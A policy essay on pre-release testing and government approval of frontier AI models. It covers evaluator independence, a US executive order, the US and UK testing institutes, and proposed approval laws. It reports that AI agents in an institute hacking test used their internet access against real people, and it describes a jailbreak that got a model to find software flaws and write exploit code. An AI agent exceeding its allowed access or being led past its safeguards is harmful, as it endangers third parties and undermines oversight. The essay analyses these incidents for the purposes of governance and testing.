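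Qualified evaluators are few, and many also share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the developers' staff, so even a financially independent evaluator can overlook the same dangers as the company. Kalkar and colleagues add that the new laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect the employers, schools and public agencies that use them. They propose licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that an evaluator approved to test an AI classroom tutor would need separate approval to test a model's hacking ability. But covering more uses would spread the few qualified evaluators more thinly, which is a reason to begin with the most dangerous models.

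Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an authority can check today, such as an evaluator's expertise and conflicts of interest, and add approved test methods as researchers validate them. Nguyen and colleagues also say that unresolved design questions don't justify delay.

The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported. The Illinois audits and the California designations are not due until 2028. Developers will therefore choose their first auditors and negotiate the terms before most of the planned supervision exists, and any authority established later will have to change existing contracts and habits.

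## The case for government testing without a veto

Proper supervision of private evaluators may take years to build, but a government's own staff can test models much sooner. Under this proposal, a public agency would test each frontier model before release and report its findings, but the developer would still decide whether to release it. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials in Washington wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them.

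### What a government can add

Testers can't tell whether Heron could help with a nerve agent or an attack on a power grid unless they know which steps real attackers find hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. In a June 2026 proposal for a federal law, OpenAI said no private company can replicate certain government assets, including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. The Institute for Security and Technology agreed that these assets are real but pointed out that the agencies holding them have no working arrangements for sharing them with model testers, who would also need security clearances.

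A public agency also gets its money from the legislature rather than from clients, so it has no commercial reason to pass a model, though it may have political ones.

The agency's findings can also help people other than the developer. If it discovers that Heron can break into software that many hospitals use, it can warn the hospitals and the software's maker, who can then repair the flaw before criminals get the model. The warning helps even if Heron comes out on schedule. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings inform its work with national security partners and foreign counterparts as well as with AI companies.

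A veto would require more certainty than the tests can provide. Evaluators can't yet rule out a harmful capability, so an agency with the power to block releases would have to accept either many false alarms or many misses, and defend each decision to a company losing money every day. An agency that only reports can admit that it is unsure. The Institute for Security and Technology also sees legitimate value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its release. But without a veto, a finding has no effect unless the developer fixes the model, defenders fix their systems, or customers and the press object.

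### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

A government that tests models doesn't have to do all the checking itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems to see who does which parts of the work. Eight were American, including those for aircraft safety, medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and radio devices. The ninth was the European Union's auditing of large online platforms. They used these cases to derive a three-step logic for choosing an auditor.

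The government first asks how critical an audit is. An audit is critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the evidence is sensitive. Critical audits should be done by a public body or an auditor it appoints. The government then asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. If there are many audits, this favours private firms, since no agency could do them all. Finally, the government matches each kind of audit to the auditor whose strengths it needs.

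In aviation, where the stakes are high, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are numerous and relatively harmless, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take part directly in tests that concern national security, use secret information or need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's management and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks. For example, government specialists would try to elicit Heron's hacking ability, while a private firm checked whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. This division need not be permanent, because in several industries they studied, public bodies learned enough from their own inspections to write standard guidelines,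 and private auditors later took over some of the work.

To estimate how many people a public body would need, Stein and colleagues counted the public staff who work on audits in the American systems. They then scaled the numbers to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion, its approximate size in 2024:

| Field | Public staff for audits | Scaled to the 2024 AI industry |
|---|---|---|
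| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public auditors if AI's risks remain high and a few companies continue to dominate the industry. They call the figures rough approximations. One weakness is that the method scales staff with the industry's revenue, so a tenfold rise in revenue would mean ten times the staff, even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

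Their estimate that a single threat may need up to a dozen auditors is more useful here. An agency testing five models at once for four threats each would need up to 240 people, which is also in the hundreds.

The nine cases show how governments divide the work, but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show whether the division succeeds. One case is the monitoring of financial securities, where private rating agencies failed badly before the 2008 crisis. The study is therefore better evidence of what a serious public tester would cost than of how much it would improve safety.

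### Executive Order 14409

The United States adopted a voluntary form of government testing on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). If Heron's developer took part, the process would run as follows:

1. Government agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold. The order gave them 60 days to do this.
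2. While Heron is still in development, its developer asks whether the model crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to Heron for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets.
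4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive Heron early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases Heron more widely when it chooses. The order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not to the public. The length was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

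The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. This gives defenders a direct benefit from early access, the best feature of the scheme. A drawback is that the threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a pathogen.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of further gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the risks. It added that government systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. The order also provides no new money.

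The NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that nobody outside this process can catch its errors, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on developers' money. This would add time, but the agencies would still make the final decision.

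### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework due by August 1. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House announced it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the companies taking part would see the details. CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework by September 10, and it does not appear to have done so since.

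It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, as in Hassabis' plan, but not the length of a review, who receives which results, or how a developer can challenge a designation. A new company has to guess at these rules, while its largest competitors have read them. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the framework to be published, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

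One detail that became public is that the framework would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because published weights can't be recalled, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

It is also uncertain how voluntary the scheme is. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials had also used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* described reports that partner lists would need explicit government approval, although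 a White House official said the government doesn't approve releases.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the result a system of "soft compliance", in which a company can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Her comments appeared in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report. If she is right, American developers face something close to a veto in practice, but without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a law could provide.

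### CAISSI

The Commerce Department's CAISI tests models under separate agreements with developers. The early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those agreements didn't require anyone to tell the public about the tests. Other developers had joined by May 2026, but such an agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it.

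CAISSI is small for this task. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people, far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues thought necessary, and leaves nothing for computing.

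Its leadership has been unstable too. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This matters more when an agency cannot block a release. If CAISSI warned Heron's developer about a serious flaw and the developer ignored the warning, customers and legislators would have no way of knowing. Private warnings can still lead to repairs, but they work best when the developer already wants to fix the problem.

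Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and publishing the results would make it easier to tell whether anyone had softened them.

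### AISI

The UK has given its AI Security Institute (AISI) a budget of roughly $80 million, going by the Associated Press's comparison. AISI was founded in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting skilled staff despite paying less than the private sector. Safety organisations around the world use its testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

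This record is the best evidence that a public body can do useful work without a veto. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer disagrees with a finding, because AISI works with companies that have chosen to cooperate. AISI has no legal power to demand a model and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, relies on developers' goodwill.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI wants to work with them on good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The paper also warns that some risks now appear during a model's development, which a test shortly before release would catch late.

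A public tester can also have accidents. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September. The pause was sensible, but if a country has only one qualified tester, nobody else can take over during a pause.

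### American tests first

Relying on goodwill leaves AISI exposed to decisions by the US government as well as by AI companies. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the US government had reviewed the models. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, attributed the news to Politico, which had spoken to a senior American official. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received them.

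The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI.

The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

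The order of testing matters even when both governments eventually get access. If AISI had to wait while American officials used their full 30 days, AISI would have only 12 of the 42 days before Heron's release. Simultaneous testing would avoid this and give the developer a second opinion early enough to act on it. A UK law requiring access would solve only part of the problem, since American developers might still have to choose between complying with it and granting a request from their own government.

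### Mandatory testing with a deadline

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI proposed making testing compulsory without giving the agency a veto. Once CAISSI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISSI would test their capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. A separate threshold would determine which later versions needed another test.

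The law would also give CAISSI a deadline. If the agency missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. A failure by Congress to fund the agency would therefore not delay a release beyond the deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the capacity to test their models. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and the agency has three teams, each needing the full 30 days to test one model. If five developers submit models in the same week, two will be released before their tests are finished. Competing developers often release models close together, so the requirement would be most likely to fail when the most models arrive.

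The deadline also gives developers a reason to want a slow, underfunded agency. OpenAI has not publicly acted on that incentive. Its plan calls for more money and faster hiring at the centre, and the Associated Press noted that the company had urged policymakers to give the centre more support. A draft bill in the House implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times the current amount. The Institute thinks the main difficulty at that level would be paying scarce experts and building classified computing facilities, rather than buying ordinary computing power.

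It suggests either matching the agency's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. A two-week extension, for example, would give the agency time to finish without letting it hold a model indefinitely. The rules could also require developers to announce that a test was incomplete, so that customers would not mistake an untested model for one that had passed.

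None of these changes would prevent a developer from rejecting the result. The agency could finish on time and report that Heron gives serious help with building a biological weapon, and the developer could still release the model the next day, though it would have to publish the finding and might later face lawsuits. The Institute considers these pressures workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a court judgment can undo a catastrophe.

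## The case for government approval before release

Under a system of government approval, Heron would stay inside the company until a public authority decided that the evidence was good enough.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. Under its definition, a regulator requires a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. A law that only makes developers report their test results does not qualify, nor does a licence that anyone can get by paying a fee. The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines.

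### Evidence that developers would not otherwise produce

Requiring approval gives developers a financial reason to run tests they would otherwise skip. Suppose a study of whether a model called Heron helps novices make a pathogen costs $20 million, and the developer expects the study to save only $5 million in lawsuits. Without an approval requirement, the developer skips the study. If the authority won't consider Heron without the study, and releasing Heron would earn $1 billion, the developer pays for the study.

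Carpenter and Ezell make the same point in general terms. A regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the company would, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's prescribed methods more closely. Most of the cost of such a system comes from these tests rather than the final decision. The company also expects to submit later products to the same regulator, and a reputation for careful work can make the next approval likelier and faster.

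AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that requiring approval can produce public knowledge. It cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute would also make AI developers prove the benefits they advertise, because nobody can weigh risks against unproven benefits.

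The power to keep a product off the market is also a stronger threat than a fine. AI Now observes that rich technology companies budget for fines, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without approval. The institute found that the FDA is significantly less able to act once a product is on sale.

Approval before release matters most when a model could cause harm that nobody can undo. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, describes a liquid medicine that an American company checked in 1937 for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and a year later Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Government inspectors could collect the remaining bottles, but they could not collect every copy of a model's weights after publication.

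### A certificate for Heron

The scheme in *Certified Safe* borrows from aircraft type certification and starts long before release. If Heron's planned training run exceeded a computing threshold, the developer would need permission to begin. It would have to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how Heron's abilities would progress, and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place.

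While Heron trained under monitoring, the regulator would list specific requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The experiments would take place after training. If the results met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer may release Heron and which precautions must continue afterwards.

Agreeing on the list of tests early keeps the regulator from inventing a new objection in the final week and the developer from choosing its tests after seeing which ones Heron passes.

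But *Certified Safe* names writing the list as one of five major challenges, along with designing reliable experiments, stopping developers from using unapproved models internally, finding a better filter than computing power, and limiting the burden on American innovation. Its most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluation methods, start specifying what makes a model ready for release, and improve tracking of large uses of computing power. A government could do all three before it had any power to refuse a model.

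### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Approval suits medicines partly because of conditions that may not hold for AI. Carpenter and Ezell discuss these conditions but stress that later policy or changes in the industry could create the missing ones.

One difficulty is deciding what the regulator has approved. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same thing, but developers and customers keep changing a model like Heron. Carpenter and Ezell reply that the law partly defines the unit of regulation even for drugs, and that researchers are working on models that resist harmful modification. A legislature could therefore specify which changes in training, tools or test scores make a model count as new, though any definition will miss some dangerous changes and catch some harmless ones.

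A thief can copy an unreleased model's weights and use them, whereas an abandoned drug usually goes unused. Some proposals, including *Certified Safe*, therefore require permission for training as well as release.

Approval is easier when an industry consists of a few large firms with staff to deal with regulators, as frontier AI roughly does today. Cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers, and the business that deploys a model may know too little about it to test it properly. Carpenter and Ezell answer that rising costs may keep the industry concentrated, and that regulation leads companies to set up compliance departments, which make them easier to observe. Medicine also relies on doctors and insurers who can refuse a bad drug, and AI has few equivalents so far.

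The most serious mismatch is that drug regulators know more about the harms they are looking for. They know to check for liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming covers only the scenarios that testers choose, as did the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

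Carpenter and Ezell reply that testers can learn more by studying a model's internal workings, watching it in realistic simulations and attacking it with prompts than by using any one method alone. They also warn regulators against imposing the harshest restriction whenever somebody can imagine a terrible outcome. These replies reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. AI Now is more doubtful, and thinks FDA-style approval fits finished applications much better than general-purpose models. An authority could avoid listing every harm by approving Heron only against a few named threats, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. It would then have to say plainly that approval doesn't show Heron is safe from other dangers.

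A regulator can't rely on even a good test unless it can tell whether the developer ran it properly. In banking, Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 examiners in American government agencies, and banks send their regulators hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers disclosed far less in 2024. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2026 narrow this gap, but only for companies that let them in.

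Finally, a developer might hide a model or train it abroad. Large training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect many of them, though detection would work less well if efficient methods let small groups build dangerous models. Countries might also use lax rules to compete for developers. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in drug regulation, Europe instead moved towards stricter American standards. That is encouraging, but a dangerous model can affect people in countries that refused to approve it, so international agreement is more important for AI than for drugs.

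Their broader answer is that regulators learn over time. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to remove products from sale, and regulators gained a general veto over new drugs decades later. They concede that the analogy fails for the worst AI risks, because a society might not recover from the disaster it would need to learn from. Governments therefore need to learn from tests and minor incidents while the stakes are still low.

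### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model, although no law required its approval before release. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

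At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

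Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, but it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the letter did give a general reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The two worries are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more if a hostile intelligence service can use the model.

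Anthropic then tried Amazon's examples on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the test results, but it named the models. The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's particular jailbreak added little danger, though it doesn't rule out a more dangerous one.

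To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the public gained little from the withdrawal beyond protection against one narrow technique.

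The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It also offered earlier access to new models and computing power for government tests. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

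### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the release with 20 partners.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further, telling staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. It objected to making the process permanent because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

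The Commerce Department's centre ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the company announced a public launch for July 9, about two weeks after the limited preview began. A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted," that the tests and meetings were voluntary, and that companies alone decided when to release.

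### Control without published rules

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said these events revealed "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI because it expects this to bring political favouritism and give the industry influence over its regulator. But it considers informal approval worse. When Congress creates a regulator, the law defines its powers, and the regulator has to give public reasons that companies and scientists can challenge, whereas Anthropic could only negotiate in private. Cato adds that nobody knows what made Fable or GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough.

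Secrecy also makes political bias hard to prove or disprove. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that officials were singling the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider concern about powerful models, although Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties. A written explanation would also have helped the government if its reasons were sound.

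Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said that this kind of letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

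That makes it a fast tool, which is useful when a hostile government may already be using a model. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the fear of foreign military use, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide.

Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process. His remark supports Cato's reading more than the White House's.

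The legal authority for the June order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that export controls don't cover. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this is a stretch. A customer sued on June 23 to have the order overturned. A clear statute would let the government act in a real emergency without having to argue that a chatbot's reply is an export.

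### Three ways to block a model

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to the approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell describe. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim and colleagues report that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves, and that AI agents acting out of control were a warning not to repeat that mistake.

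The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues say the government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Both proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's bill is narrower. Politico published it on October 16, after the company circulated it confidentially in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress.

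These designs differ most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose tests suggest a 30% chance that Heron gives serious help with a biological weapon. An approval rule like the MONITOR Act's would let the authority withhold permission until the developer had done more tests. A power to block, which the SAFE AI Act draft provides, would require the regulator to decide with the evidence it already had. Anthropic's bill would require government lawyers to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, and a 30% chance with no known plot might well not be enough.

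Under Anthropic's bill, a judge would have to agree before the government could block a model, so a mistaken official couldn't block one alone. Under an approval requirement, a developer who was refused would normally have to go to court afterwards, with its model off the market in the meantime. Requiring a judge's agreement first protects developers better against the kind of abuse Cato fears. It protects the public less well, because judges rarely know much about model testing and the government would bear the burden of proof on a question that today's tests often can't settle.

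### What a fair decision rule needs

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process begins with a published standard that developers can meet. A standard of "no jailbreaks" would be unworkable, since Anthropic believes that no company can yet prevent them all, and a rule that disqualified a model for any narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases.

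Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a more useful scale. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability.

A public body would have to adopt and adjust such a scale, because the companies drafting it would also be subject to it. Comparing each model with existing tools is also flawed, because if every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes while the total danger keeps rising. The standard therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a level of help with biological weapons that no public model may give, regardless of what its competitors can do.

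If the authority gives its reasons in writing, the developer knows what to fix. Anthropic needed a way to verify users if the problem with Fable was access by foreign intelligence services, but a better classifier might have been enough if the problem was the jailbreak. When the evidence is secret, the authority can publish a summary and show the rest to company staff with security clearances and to whoever hears an appeal.

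A deadline matters because a developer can't appeal until there is a decision. When time runs out, the rules could require the authority to approve the model, refuse it, or explain a single short extension. OpenAI instead proposed automatic permission at that point for government testing. Emergency orders also need an expiry date, like the 45-day limit on provisional orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

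The appeal should go to people who did not make the original decision, who understand the tests and who can see the secret evidence. It also has to be quick, since a lawsuit could outlast a model's time at the frontier. A new model's release can wait for the result. For a model already in use, the authority could first restrict the dangerous function or the riskiest customers. Anthropic's customers also deserved a hearing. Spencer Fane notes that the order disrupted their businesses, but the government gave them no notice and no say.

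If only developers can appeal, however, the authority will face challenges only to its refusals, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A legislature could correct this by letting an independent evaluator or another public agency demand a review of an approval before the model is released.

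## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even an authority that can refuse a model needs an honest report to base its decision on. At present the developer usually chooses its outside evaluator and often pays the fee, so the evaluator knows it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. It can be lenient without lying, by ending its elicitation early or describing a serious flaw in mild words.

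### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an evaluator is deciding how hard to test Heron. Thorough testing would cost it $1 million and reveal a serious flaw. The evaluator could instead run a quick check and report no problems.

The developer's future business is worth $4 million in profit to the evaluator, and reporting the flaw would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. A clean report therefore preserves $2 million in expected profit and saves $1 million of work, a gain of $3 million. But there is a 5% chance that somebody later exposes the report as false and the evaluator loses its licence, worth $10 million, so the expected cost is $500,000.

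All these numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare reforms:

| Arrangement | Gain from a false clean report | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $3 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Higher fees make the licence worth $16 million | $3 million | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |
| An outside body assigns the evaluator at a fixed fee | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
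| Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 25% | $3 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Assignment and repeat checks together | $1 million | $2.5 million | –$1.5 million |

Evaluators who are assigned rather than chosen by the client are no longer rewarded for pleasing it, but they can still save money by skipping work. Repeat checks alone make skipping work risky, but evaluators still have a reason to please the client to keep its business. In this example, the evaluator is better off financially being honest only when the two reforms are combined. The developer would then have to offer a bribe of more than $1.5 million to get a clean report. Higher fees have little effect while exposure is unlikely, but with both other reforms in place, they would raise the expected cost of a false report from $2.5 million to $4 million.

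### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on such reforms comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

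Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The rules nevertheless looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

The researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the audit rules appeared to cover. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reformed system had four new features:

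- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
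- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

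The reforms reduced these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting remained. In the reformed system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account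 for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

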